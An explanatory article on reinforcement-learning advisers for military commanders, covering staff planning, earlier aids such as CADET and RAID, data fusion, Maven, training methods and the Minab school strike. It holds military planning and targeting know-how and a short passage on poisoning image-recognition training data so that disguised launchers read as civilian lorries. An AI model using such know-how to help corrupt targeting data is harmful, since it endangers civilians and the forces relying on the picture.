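# Reinforcement-learning decision-support systems as advisers to military commanders

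## What a reinforcement-learning adviser to a commander is

A reinforcement-learning adviser to a commander is software that recommends military plans. It has learned by trial and error in a simulated war which choices tend to earn a high score. It is a type of decision-support system, which informs or recommends while a person keeps the authority to decide. The US military has paid for attempts at planning software since the 1980s, and the early ones used knowledge that engineers and officers wrote down by hand. Reinforcement learning gets this knowledge from experience instead, though the experience is nearly always simulated.

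### How a headquarters plans

Planning is the job of the commander's staff, the officers who handle intelligence, operations, supply and other functions. They start with an estimate of the situation, which covers where the friendly and enemy forces are, what the terrain and available time allow, and what the higher headquarters has ordered. Then they draft several courses of action, each a complete candidate plan specifying which forces do what, where, when and for what purpose. The US Army calls this process the Military Decision-Making Process. Branch (2018) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Operational-Level Planning* that the Army has planned in the same basic way since 1972.

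*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes how a division, a formation of some 12,000 soldiers and over 3,000 weapons, plans an operation. The commander typically has at least three courses of action to consider, each a sketch on a map with a short written statement. Three or four officers then spend two to eight hours expanding the sketches into hundreds of supporting tasks and playing them against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous responses. Soldiers call this war-gaming. In US joint doctrine it is a cycle of action, reaction and counteraction, according to Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*. The officers record the result in a chart with time periods across the top and functions such as manoeuvre, logistics and intelligence down the side. War-gaming is meant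 to show whether the plan is feasible and where units have to act together, and nobody expects the battle to follow the chart. The commander then compares the results and chooses a course of action.

In practice, staffs often skip war-gaming. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026) describes how a division in a large war folds planning into its daily meetings, where a morning-style update replaces a fresh analysis of the mission and a working group drafts the courses of action. The paper adds that observers at division exercises typically see a plan go straight from drafting to targeting without anyone war-gaming it against the enemy. War-gaming takes more hours than any other planning step, which is a large part of why software that could do it in minutes appeals to staffs.

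The difficulty of planning depends on the level of war. The tactical level covers a single fight, such as a company clearing a street or a battalion holding a bridge. At the operational level, commanders combine battles, movements and supply into a campaign across a theatre. The strategic level concerns what the war is for and what the country will spend on it. Branch matches each level to an Army planning method: a short set of troop-leading procedures for small units, the Military Decision-Making Process for the operational level, and a looser "design" method for strategic problems, where the first difficulty is defining the problem. Commanders' interest in AI is strongest at the operational level, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, but most of the experiments are tactical.

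### Reinforcement learning in one small example

Suppose a supply company has to get its trucks to a bridge before dawn. A road through a town will get them there on time, unless the enemy is waiting in the town. A track along a ridge is safe but slow.

The *state* is the information the software uses to choose: the trucks' position, the hour, the fuel, and whether a drone has reported on the town. The *action* is taking the road or the ridge. The *reward* is a number that the designers assign to the outcome to represent what the commander cares about. For example, they might give 10 for arriving on time and 4 for arriving late, and subtract 1 for every truck lost. The *policy* is the rule, produced by training, that maps states to actions.

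At first the software picks routes more or less at random in a simulator. Suppose that on nights with no drone report the simulated enemy ambushes the road half the time, and that an ambush makes the convoy late and destroys eight trucks. The road then scores 10 on a night without an ambush and −4 on a night with one, an average of 3. The ridge always scores 4, so over thousands of runs the training shifts the policy towards the ridge. When the drone reports an empty town, ambushes happen only one night in ten, the road averages 8.6, and the policy shifts towards the road. Without any officer writing the rule down, the software learns the sensible policy of taking the road if the drone reports the town clear and the ridge otherwise.

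The quality of the rule depends on the numbers used to compute it. Halving the penalty for a lost truck makes the road average 5 even without a drone report, which reverses the advice although nothing about the town has changed.

A real course of action involves thousands of such choices by many units, against an enemy who is also choosing, and the consequences of a choice may not appear for hours. Taking the ridge tonight may burn fuel that the company needs tomorrow. Reinforcement learning accounts for these delays by training the policy on the total reward over a whole run, so the trouble an early choice causes later counts against it. Engineers turn the policy into an adviser by showing its choice on a screen as a recommendation and leaving the order to the commander.

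### Planning aids built on hand-written knowledge

In the older approach, people wrote the rules. One of its clearest successes was DART, a program for working out how to move military materials across the world. Branch recounts that planners used it in the Persian Gulf War and that two US commands credited it with repaying 30 years of research funding. ARES, a 1986 Army project to help plan a corps's battles, did much worse because computers of the time could not usefully model many units acting at once.

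CADET (the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool), an Army-funded program from the late 1990s, performed the war-gaming step. It took the commander's sketch as a set of two to twenty high-level tasks. Using rules its developers had written, it broke these into smaller tasks, assigned them to units, worked out routes and timings, and estimated losses and fuel. As it added tasks, it applied other rules to predict what the enemy would probably do and decide how friendly forces should respond. About 20 seconds later, a laptop displayed a plan of up to 500 actions for an officer to correct.

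The commander still set the plan's overall concept. Kott and colleagues rejected game-theoretic methods, which search for their own strategy, partly because the result might not follow the commander's concept. A reinforcement-learning planner also searches for its own strategy.

In one test, nine officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded plans for five scenarios without knowing which ones came from CADET. The grades for CADET's plans and human plans were statistically indistinguishable, and a CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, compared with 16 for a human one. But a retired officer had lightly edited CADET's plans before the grading. No one carried out the plans, so the test measured only whether they looked competent to experienced officers. The Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, integrated CADET into several experimental planning systems up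 to about 2002, and it influenced DARPA's next effort.

That effort was RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making), which DARPA funded from 2004 to 2008 (Kott, Buchler and Schaefer, 2015, *Kinetic and Cyber*). RAID predicted what an enemy in a city would do over the next half hour and suggested countermoves. One module used approximate game-solving to estimate each side's best moves, and another looked for feints and hidden forces. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes the first trials. A commander fought each simulated battle twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with a staff of four experienced officers doing the same job. Live players controlled the insurgents and could not tell whether the commander was using RAID or the staff.

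The commander did better with RAID than with the staff in 11 of 18 pairs, and RAID's average score was higher. Ownby and Kott conclude that RAID was at least as good as the staff. The results suggest it was about as good, but they are weak evidence that it was better, since a fair coin gives 11 or more heads in 18 tosses about a quarter of the time. The conditions were also favourable, because each battle covered one square kilometre and both sides could see every unit on the map. DARPA planned to cut that information sharply in later phases.

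Stilman Advanced Strategies says in an award summary on the small-business research site Inknowvation that it built RAID's adversarial-reasoning component. The Army now has a related system called LG-RAID, named after the firm's "linguistic geometry" method. Soldiers in Washington State were learning to use it in March 2026, according to a photo caption in DVIDS's *Multi-Domain Command-Pacific LG-RAID Training* (2026).

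Deep Green, which DARPA launched in 2008, was the most ambitious of these programs. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's Commander's Aid* quotes the plan, in which the commander would sketch options by hand while talking and software would turn the sketch into a full course of action. A fast combat model (Blitzkrieg) would then generate many possible futures from it. Once the battle began, a component called Crystal Ball would use incoming reports to update the odds of each future, discard the unlikely ones and prompt the commander to prepare options for those becoming more likely. "Leaders from the field generally do not want machine-generated courses of action," DARPA wrote, so it gave the software only a modest part in inventing plans, at first by varying human ones.

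The sketching tool is the one component that clearly continued to be developed and used. Army Technology's *DARPA seeks speech sketch interfaces for C2 systems* reports a contract for it in the program's third phase. In a later trial, 12 soldiers placed units and symbols on a map 235 per cent faster with it than with the Army's standard system, and Army and Marine Corps organisations adopted it for planning exercises. The tool helped officers record their own plans but did no forecasting.

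In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory (2021) argue that rule-based programs share a weakness that limits them. They work well until something new turns up, such as a weapon or a tactic, which happens all the time in war. Someone then has to rewrite the rules by hand, at great expense.

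### Learned planners and language models

A reinforcement-learning planner is meant to work without expert rules. Goecks and colleagues trained an "artificial commander" this way in an adapted version of the video game StarCraft II and in a military simulator called OpSim, where it commanded a friendly force against a simulated enemy. They report that it did significantly better than both human and doctrine-based baselines, though only in those simulators. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) notes that NATO has set up a team to study how reinforcement learning could support decisions. DARPA's SCEPTER program looks for courses of action in simulated war.

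Reinforcement learning removes only some of the manual work. Training takes millions of simulated steps, so it needs a simulator that runs much faster than real time and still gets terrain, weapons and visibility roughly right. If the enemy fields a new missile, somebody has to model it correctly in the simulator, although nobody has to write rules for countering it.

Language-model advisers are a different technology from reinforcement-learning advisers, though the press and vendors often call both "AI". They use a large language model to draft or compare plans in text. One example is the Army Research Laboratory's COA-GPT. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, calls it experimental, and an announcement in Soldier Systems Daily describes it as a testbed for trials with soldiers. The Army's staff college has tried using language models to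 war-game courses of action, and Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes the experiment with some enthusiasm.

Reinforcement-learning planners can be confused with language models because developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train language models too. But language models are usually rewarded for answers that people rate highly or that a program can check, such as a correct sum. They don't practise the battle they are writing about, even in simulation, whereas a reinforcement-learning planner has run through it many times in a simulator that may be wrong. The two therefore fail differently, and good results for one are poor evidence about the other.

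### Advice and autonomous weapons

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with no further human decision. Probasco and colleagues do not count software as decision support when it physically controls a system, such as a missile steering itself in its last seconds or a swarm of drones, because no person is using its output to make a choice. Engineers could connect the same learned policy to a commander's screen or to a vehicle's controls, but it is an adviser only in the first case. The distinction is less clear in products that combine both roles. Probasco and colleagues describe demonstrations in which a single chat-style assistant analyses intelligence, drafts courses of action and sends commands directly to an uncrewed vehicle. The distinction is also less clear when a commander approves every recommendation without reading it.

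### What is in use in late 2026

Reinforcement-learning planners are still mostly research prototypes. Armed forces instead use LG-RAID, language-model products, and data platforms such as the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which collects battlefield information and supports targeting. A Marine Corps official quoted by AFCEA says many new suppliers now build tools to work with Maven. US forces have used AI in the war with Iran. In September 2026 a US division used a supply-forecasting aid called Navigator during an exercise in Japan, according to a release from its vendor, Gallatin AI, in Soldier Systems Daily (2026). Such releases are weak evidence of how well a product works. Vendors also rarely publish what their products contain, so some fielded tools may have learned planning components that outsiders cannot see.

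### From data to decision

A reinforcement-learning planner's advice passes through five stages: data, training, reward, options and decision. In the supply convoy example, the data is the drone's report on the town. Training in a simulator produces the policy, using the ambush rate the simulator's builders assumed. The reward includes a value for a truck. The options are the road and the ridge, shown side by side with whatever reasons the system can give. The commander makes the decision, and may know something the system doesn't, such as a report from an hour ago that rain has washed out the ridge track.

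## Combining data from land, sea, air, space and cyber into one picture

In the convoy example, the planner had only one drone report about one town. A headquarters running a campaign gets reports from ships, aircraft, satellites, patrols and computer networks, and many are late, duplicated or wrong. Data fusion means combining these reports into one estimate of the situation.

### From reports to an estimate

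Suppose an enemy brigade, a force of a few thousand soldiers, may be gathering at a river crossing. A patrol hears engines. A ship off the coast picks up radio traffic, a drone films lorries under trees, and a satellite photographs fresh tracks in a field. A cyber team finds a fuel order in the enemy's supply computers. The fusion software first puts these reports into a common format and keeps the time, place, source and likely error of each. Image-recognition software can turn the pictures into short statements, such as "eleven vehicles, probably lorries".

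The software then aligns the reports in time and place. If the satellite passed over 20 minutes before the drone, a column driving at 30 km/h has covered 10 kilometres in between. So the software moves the older sighting forward along the likely roads and widens the area where the column might now be.

Next the software decides which reports concern the same object, a step called data association. To judge whether the lorries in the video made the tracks in the field, it checks whether the vehicle types match and whether errors in the reported positions could explain the distance between the two sightings. Ten sightings can be paired with ten known vehicles in more than 3.6 million ways, so the software discards implausible pairs before comparing the rest. Merging two columns by mistake removes one from the map, while splitting one column into two leads the staff to plan against a force that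 doesn't exist.

Once the reports are grouped, the software estimates each object's position and identity. It gives more weight to precise reports. If their errors are independent, it usually weights each position by the inverse of its squared error, so a drone fix accurate to 100 metres counts 100 times as much as a radio fix accurate to one kilometre. The Kalman filter, a standard method, repeats this weighting as new reports come in and predicts the object's movement between them. The software can estimate identity in a similar way, by calculating how well each report fits a combat brigade, a supply column or an empty field.

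Finally, software or officers infer what the enemy is doing. For example, fuel and bridging equipment near a river suggest a crossing. Armies call this kind of analysis Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) present a South Korean design for a complete planning system in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*. They warn that careless analysis makes predictions of the enemy's plan less accurate, and that manoeuvre plans based on those predictions may then fail. The planner therefore needs to know both the estimate and how uncertain it is.

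### Planning on a belief

Unlike a chess program, which receives the whole board as input, a military planning system never has complete information about the battlefield. Researchers call this partial observability. The system has to act on a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible situation.

Bayes' rule gives the way to update a belief when a report arrives. It is simplest in odds:

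new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a report arrives when the thing is true than when it is false.

Suppose the staff think there is a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the brigade is at the crossing, and each sensor is four times as likely to report it there when it is there as when it is not. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by four. The first raises them to 1 to 1 (50 per cent), the second to 4 to 1 (80 per cent) and the third to 16 to 1 (94 per cent).

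It matters whether the reports are independent. Suppose one headquarters summarised the first report and another forwarded the summary, so that the second and third reports only repeat the first. Once the first report exists, the repeats are equally likely whether or not the brigade is there, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that it is there remains 50 per cent.

Beliefs also have to change between reports, because the enemy moves. The full update covers both effects:

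b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here b is the old belief, a is the action just taken and o is the new report. The sum on the right gives the probability of each new situation s′ from movement alone. The first factor then raises the probability of situations that fit the report and lowers that of the others, and the software rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. If the brigade has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in any hour and nothing replaces it, a 94 per cent belief that it is there falls to 50 per cent after six hours without news. Because reports lose value with age, three independent ones from this morning can be worth no more than one from a minute ago.

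No computer can list every possible situation in a real campaign. Twenty enemy units that could each be in any of 50 places make about 10³⁴ combinations. Engineers approximate, either by keeping and updating a few thousand sample situations or by using a neural network that builds and stores a summary of past reports. The samples are easier to check because an officer can look at them on a map.

### The US effort to link its sensors

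The US services bought their sensors and command systems separately, and many of them have difficulty exchanging data. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's effort to connect them. The Pentagon set the goals in 2019 and added allies in 2023. *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes CJADC2 as a concept meant to guide many separate purchases. GAO found that operations centres still largely depended on "swivel chair" work, in which analysts read data on several screens and type it into another system.

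The early aim was to connect every sensor to every shooter. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely see this as unrealistic. A requirements document from October 2024 instead lists 12 functions, including tracking targets continuously across domains, generating courses of action, and selecting the best ones. Researchers hope a reinforcement-learning planner could do the last two.

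Progress has been slow. The Army, Navy and Air Force each have their own linking programme, and GAO found no framework for guiding spending or measuring results. Officials at several of the commands that run US operations could not explain how their projects fitted into the wider effort. GAO's website still listed all three of its recommendations as open in early 2026. But some individual links do work. In one experiment, the Pentagon's AI office joined two large data systems so that planners could see at once whether supplies would support a proposed course of action. Central Command's staff had previously gathered the operational and supply information separately and combined it in slides.

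### What the Maven Smart System does with the data

The Maven Smart System is the closest thing the US military has to a shared picture in everyday use. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and the software company Palantir is its main contractor. Every regional command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

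*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system works. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models scan satellite and drone footage and put a box around each possible target, and analysts check the labels. The results appear on one map with the positions of friendly forces. When a user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare their time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects on the same screen.

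Language models process the text. A source told CBS News, in *How the military is using AI in war*, that Anthropic's model Claude mainly sifted intelligence reports, summarised findings and looked for patterns, while people made the targeting decisions. Officials cited in Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) say that Maven processes about 6 million pages a day.

The main benefit of combining the data is that it saves time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers with Maven matched the performance of an Iraq-war targeting cell of more than 2,000, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but it gives no figures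 for how often the combined picture is right.

A planning program also needs more than a shared map. CSIS describes detections, labels and ranked options, but no probability for each possible enemy situation. An officer looking at a yellow box can remember that the footage was poor, but a program that receives only the box cannot take that into account. This missing information will matter more if the Pentagon connects planning programs to Maven. The Pentagon's chief AI officer says in ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* that the department is already extending Maven into modelling and simulation.

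### Where reinforcement learning enters

Methods other than reinforcement learning do most of the fusion. Engineers train image-recognition models on labelled pictures, which works well because each picture has a right answer. Filters estimate positions, matching algorithms link sightings of the same object, and language models process documents. Reinforcement learning suits problems in which each choice changes what happens next. Here, those problems are deciding where to point the sensors and then planning with the fused picture.

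Suppose a commander can move a reserve to block a crossing where an enemy brigade may be, or keep it in the centre. Compared with keeping it in the centre, moving the reserve gains 10 points if the brigade is at the crossing and loses 20 if it is elsewhere, because the move leaves the centre exposed. If p is the probability that the brigade is at the crossing, the expected gain from moving is 10p − 20(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above two-thirds. At 60 per cent, the reserve should stay in the centre even though the brigade is probably at the crossing. A planner that treated the most likely situation as fact would move it.

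Suppose the belief that a brigade is present is 50 per cent and a drone is available. The drone reports a brigade 80 per cent of the time when one is there and 20 per cent of the time when none is. Half the time it will report one, which will raise the belief to 80 per cent and make moving the reserve worth 4 points. Otherwise the belief will fall to 20 per cent and the reserve will stay. Sending the drone is therefore worth 2 points on average, minus the points deducted for using it, while another copy of the old report would be worth nothing because it would not change the belief.

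This calculation is easy for one drone and one crossing. With 40 sensors, hundreds of places to look and an enemy who hides from drones, there are far too many possible schedules to list, and trial and error in a simulator is one way to find a good one. A policy rewarded only for reducing uncertainty may keep confirming facts that would not change any decision. It is better to reward the policy based on the score of the operation that follows, although learning is then slower.

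A simulator holds the true position of every unit. Engineers have to hide most of this from the planner during training and add the delays and errors of real sensors, or its policy will learn to depend on information it won't have in war. RAID's first trials avoided the problem by letting both sides see everything.

Engineers could also skip the separate steps and train one network to go straight from raw data to a recommendation. Park and colleagues note that critics find such systems hard to interpret. They also produce no fused picture in which a staff officer could notice that a brigade is in the wrong place.

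### How the picture goes wrong

Outdated records can remain in a modern system for years. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a US missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) puts the death toll at an estimated 120 children and nearly 200 people in all, though other counts differ. US intelligence still listed the site as a naval facility. An analyst had recorded changes there in 2019, but in a tool not linked to the official targeting database. Other staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual input, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

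*US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, published by Straight Arrow News, relays a CNN report in which sources said that the targeting systems flagged some records as out of date and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Citing the same report, Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, adds that analysts had updated records for mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed sites largely unverified. That order makes sense for missile launchers, but a building can change its use without moving. If CNN's sources are right, linking the databases would have solved only part of the problem, because commanders had already been warned that some records were out of date. These accounts rely on unnamed officials, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by July.

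Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to catch old or conflicting intelligence. It reports no evidence that the software malfunctioned. Fusion software cannot detect a conflict with a note that never reaches it. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas quotes Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, who points out that AI and people alike are only as good as their data.

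Missing data causes a different error, in which the software treats a place nobody looked at as empty. If the drone from the example flies over the crossing and reports no brigade, the belief that one is there should fall from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent. If cloud keeps the drone on the ground, the belief should stay at 20 per cent. Software that stores both cases as "no contact" will show an empty crossing after a week of bad weather. If the enemy jams drones mainly where there is something to hide, the lack of a report is weak evidence that something is there.

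Secrecy rules also leave gaps in the combined picture. Data on the current location of forces tends to be highly classified, and each level of classification may have its own networks. Some US data cannot be shared with any foreigners. GAO reports that the United States cannot put Australia and Japan in the same data-sharing environment if the two have no agreement to share data with each other. The CJADC2 plan relies partly on data-centric security, which the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025) explains as protecting the data itself as well as the systems that hold it. Two officers on different networks may still get different advice from the same planner, and neither may know what the other's picture contains.

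When reports are combined, the same observation can easily be counted more than once, and the error is hard to spot. For example, a drone sighting goes into an intelligence summary, an ally repeats the summary, and a language model condenses both into a paragraph that cites "multiple sources", although there was only one sighting. The remedy is to keep a record of where each report came from. When engineers can't tell how much data two position estimates share, they can combine them using covariance intersection, a cautious method that avoids claiming more precision than the shared data might allow.

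Deception lowers the likelihood ratio, because inflatable vehicles and fake radio traffic make reports of a brigade almost as common when it is away as when it is there. Suppose the staff think there is a 50 per cent chance that an enemy who leaves the crossing empty will put a decoy there, and that the decoy would fool every sensor as well as a real brigade would. Three sensors then report a brigade, each of which would normally be right four times as often as wrong. The staff's belief that the brigade is there should rise to only 33 per cent. More reports of this kind can never raise it above one-third, because the same decoy can fool all the sensors even though they use different wavelengths.

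An enemy can poison data by corrupting stored records or the examples that engineers use for training. Mislabelled pictures in a training set, for example, could cause an image-recognition model to classify launchers with a certain paint pattern as civilian lorries. The model might pass every ordinary test and fail only when that pattern appears. An enemy can also study a finished policy and exploit its predictable behaviour, which is a separate problem from false input.

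Cyber operations are the hardest to put on a map. A photograph of a headquarters looks the same before and after its network fails. If friendly hackers believe they have shut down an air-defence system, the only confirmation may come from the system itself, and the enemy may be pretending it is down. An intruder in friendly networks could also alter the position reports of friendly units while every sensor works normally. In such cases, most reports are about equally likely whether or not the attack succeeded (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so they should barely change the estimate.

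### A confident recommendation from a false picture

In the reserve example, suppose three reports place a brigade at the crossing. The fusion software treats them as independent and gives the planner a 94 per cent probability that the brigade is there. The planner then calculates that moving the reserve is worth about 8 points. The commander's screen shows a clear recommendation with a high probability beside it. Whether the recommendation is right depends on how the three reports arose.

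| What the three reports are | Chance that the brigade is there | Value of moving the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent sightings | 94% | +8 |
| One sighting and two copies of it | 50% | −5 |
| Three sightings of what may be a decoy | 33% | −10 |

The planner's arithmetic is correct in every row, but it starts from a false belief. A better-trained policy would make the same recommendation, perhaps more firmly. A thousand simulated battles would not reveal the mistake if they all drew their starting positions from that belief, and their agreement would make the advice look more reliable. The staff can check the input by tracing the reports to their sources or by running the plan again with the brigade somewhere else. In this case the rerun would show a loss of 20 points, which is a good reason to send the drone before moving the reserve.

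## Learning courses of action in simulated war

A reinforcement-learning planner needs to estimate the results of moving a reserve before it can recommend doing so. It learns to make such estimates in simulated battles by issuing orders, observing the combat that follows, and correcting its estimates. This cycle may run millions of times.

### One training cycle

Tiger Claw is a training scenario written by military experts at Fort Benning, a US Army post. A friendly (Blue) task force of tanks, infantry vehicles, artillery and aircraft must cross a desert riverbed with few crossing points, destroy an enemy (Red) force and seize an objective. *First-Year Report of ARL Director’s Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)* (Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Army Research Laboratory used the scenario to train its "artificial commander".

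At the start of each battle, the simulator places both forces on the map. The policy receives the information available to Blue and issues orders, such as moving a unit or attacking a position. The simulator then moves the units, resolves the combat and removes the losses. In the StarCraft II version, Blue earns 10 points for each of its platoons that crosses the riverbed and for each Red platoon it destroys. It loses 10 points for each of its platoons that retreats across the riverbed or is destroyed. The policy then receives updated information and issues more orders until the battle ends. After each batch of battles, the training program adjusts the policy.

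The program has to judge each order by what happened afterwards, including much later. It does this with the discounted return:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

Here t numbers the decisions, and Gₜ is the total credit that decision t receives. The reward straight after the decision is rₜ₊₁, the next is rₜ₊₂, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For example, an attack might lose a platoon at once (−10), change nothing at the next step, and then let Blue cross and destroy two platoons (+30). With γ at 0.9, its return Gₜ is −10 + 0.81 × 30, or about 14. With γ at 0.5, the return is −2.5, so the same attack looks like a mistake.

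A high return doesn't prove that an order was good, because a much stronger force may win whatever it does. The program therefore compares the return with what it expected. In the simplest version, the difference is

Âₜ = Gₜ − V(hₜ)

where hₜ is everything the policy has observed up to decision t, and V(hₜ) is the return that a second neural network predicts from there. Âₜ is called the advantage. If V predicted 20 and the attack returned 14, the advantage is −6 and the attack should become less likely in that situation.

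Several military experiments make this change with a method called proximal policy optimisation. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, give its core formula. The program looks for the policy that makes J as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[min(ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âₜ)]

ρₜ = π(aₜ | hₜ) / π₀(aₜ | hₜ)

θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy's neural network. π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the new policy gives order aₜ after observing hₜ, and π₀ is the same probability under the old policy, which fought the recorded battles. Their ratio ρₜ shows how much more likely the order has become. E means the average over all recorded decisions. "Clip" holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.2, and "min" takes the smaller of the two products.

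Suppose the old policy attacked 40 per cent of the time in some situation and the advantage was positive. With ε at 0.2, the program gains nothing by raising the probability above 48 per cent. If the advantage was negative, it gains nothing by lowering the probability below 32 per cent. The limit exists because the evidence comes from battles the old policy fought, and a very different policy would fight different ones.

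### Why war games are hard to learn

Trial and error works only if the policy sometimes tries a good order, and war games allow a great many orders. A player with nine units, each of which can stay put or move to one of six neighbouring hexagons, has about 40 million combinations of moves in a single turn.

The results of a policy's moves also arrive late. In Generals.io, an online war game on a grid, a player wins by capturing the opponent's base. Straka and colleagues found that a new policy, which moves at random, rarely reaches that base and so has almost nothing to learn from. They used a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly difficult scenarios, that began with the two bases two to six cells apart and widened the gap in stages, up to 28 cells.

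Another remedy is to reward the policy for exploring. Red Force Response, a British research tool, adds a small "curiosity" reward whenever the simulator produces a situation that a separate network failed to predict. Chance, Pender and colleagues found in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool* that a policy trained on both curiosity and ordinary rewards won more often than one trained on either alone.

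Hidden information causes a deeper problem, partly because there is so much to guess. In Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker, according to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025). The value of a move also depends on what the same commander would have done in other situations that look the same to the enemy. For example, if a commander leaves a flank thinly held only when a strong reserve is waiting behind it, the enemy will soon learn to avoid thin flanks.

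If attacker and defender choose north or south simultaneously, an attacker who always goes north will soon meet the whole defence there. The best policy is to choose at random, with carefully set odds. A planner that has learned this properly may recommend going north 60 per cent of the time and south 40 per cent, which is awkward to present to a staff that expects one best course of action.

### Splitting the work between levels

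Armies cope with the large number of possible orders by giving each subordinate commander a task and leaving the details to them. Engineers copy this arrangement in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where a high-level policy sets tasks, and lower-level policies or hand-written scripts carry them out.

Black and Darken (2025), in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, combined learned and scripted decisions in Atlatl, a simple simulator in which two sides fight over one or two cities on a board of hexagons. Each learned "manager" controls three units. It picks one of 49 areas of the board, and a script moves the units there and chooses their targets. The manager picks another area only when all its surviving units have arrived.

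Using a manager shortens the chain of decisions. In a game with 20 turns a side, a policy that orders six units one at a time makes 120 decisions. With the discount factor of 0.93 that Black and Darken used, a point earned after the last decision contributes only about 0.02 per cent of its value to the credit for the first. If a manager makes ten decisions in the same game, the point contributes about half its value.

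Airbus and the German Army took the idea further in the simulator ReLeGSim, where the policy commands a battalion attack, has to scout for the enemy and can call in artillery or helicopters. In the first version, the policy chose among 58,000 movement orders at each step. *AI-Based Military Decision Support Using Natural Language* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2022) replaced these with written orders of up to eight words from a vocabulary of 125. One order might send two companies to attack an enemy unit from the left, and the companies then follow scripts to carry it out. An officer can read every order and change it while the simulation runs.

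The new version reached similar results with about 38 per cent as many training samples as the old one. Möbius and colleagues caution that this isn't a full comparison, because the scripts now handle tasks that the old policy had to learn.

A manager can only combine the tactics its scripts contain, so people still have to do some of the manual rewriting that reinforcement learning was supposed to remove. Black and Darken acknowledge that their approach still needs behaviours crafted by experts.

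### Simulators fast enough to learn in

Most military simulators are built for people, who need only a few runs and a detailed picture. To gather experience fast enough for training, the Army Research Laboratory ran 75 copies of the OpSim simulator in parallel and simulated 482,000 battles in 36 hours. Running the battles one at a time would have taken 78 days.

The other way to gain speed is to simulate less detail. Chance and colleagues used two simulators for Red Force Response. Command: Modern Operations is a detailed commercial product that several armed forces use. Training ran at 85 steps per second with three copies of it. RET is much simpler, and training ran at 735 steps per second with 128 copies, but it does not model fuel, fatigue, morale or maintenance. Training in RET therefore does not penalize a policy for choosing a plan that would leave its aircraft without fuel.

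The Tiger Claw team used StarCraft II, a science-fiction video game, and represented tanks with the game's siege tanks and infantry with its marines. They took weapon ranges from public sources but estimated how much damage each unit could do and absorb, aiming for a balanced fight.

C4ISRNET's *Army AI helper would suggest actions in multidomain fights* describes a US Army tool that tests variations on a commander's plan in a simulator of ground combat. The article does not say whether the tool uses reinforcement learning. The tool's chief engineer said that cyber and electronic warfare are very difficult to model accurately. His team had considered stand-ins, such as lowering a unit's combat power or shortening the range of its systems, but the article reports no test of them.

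Cutting a missile battery's range by, say, 5 per cent in every simulation run is a better stand-in for jamming than for hacking. If a cyberattack has a 1-in-20 chance of shutting the battery down, a planner has reason to find out whether it worked before sending the aircraft. A policy trained only on shorter ranges would never learn to wait for that information.

### Starting from human plans

Engineers can save time by first training a policy to imitate people and then letting it improve by trial and error. *AGAMOTTO* (2026), which describes a prototype planning tool, finds this combination promising because pure reinforcement learning is slow.

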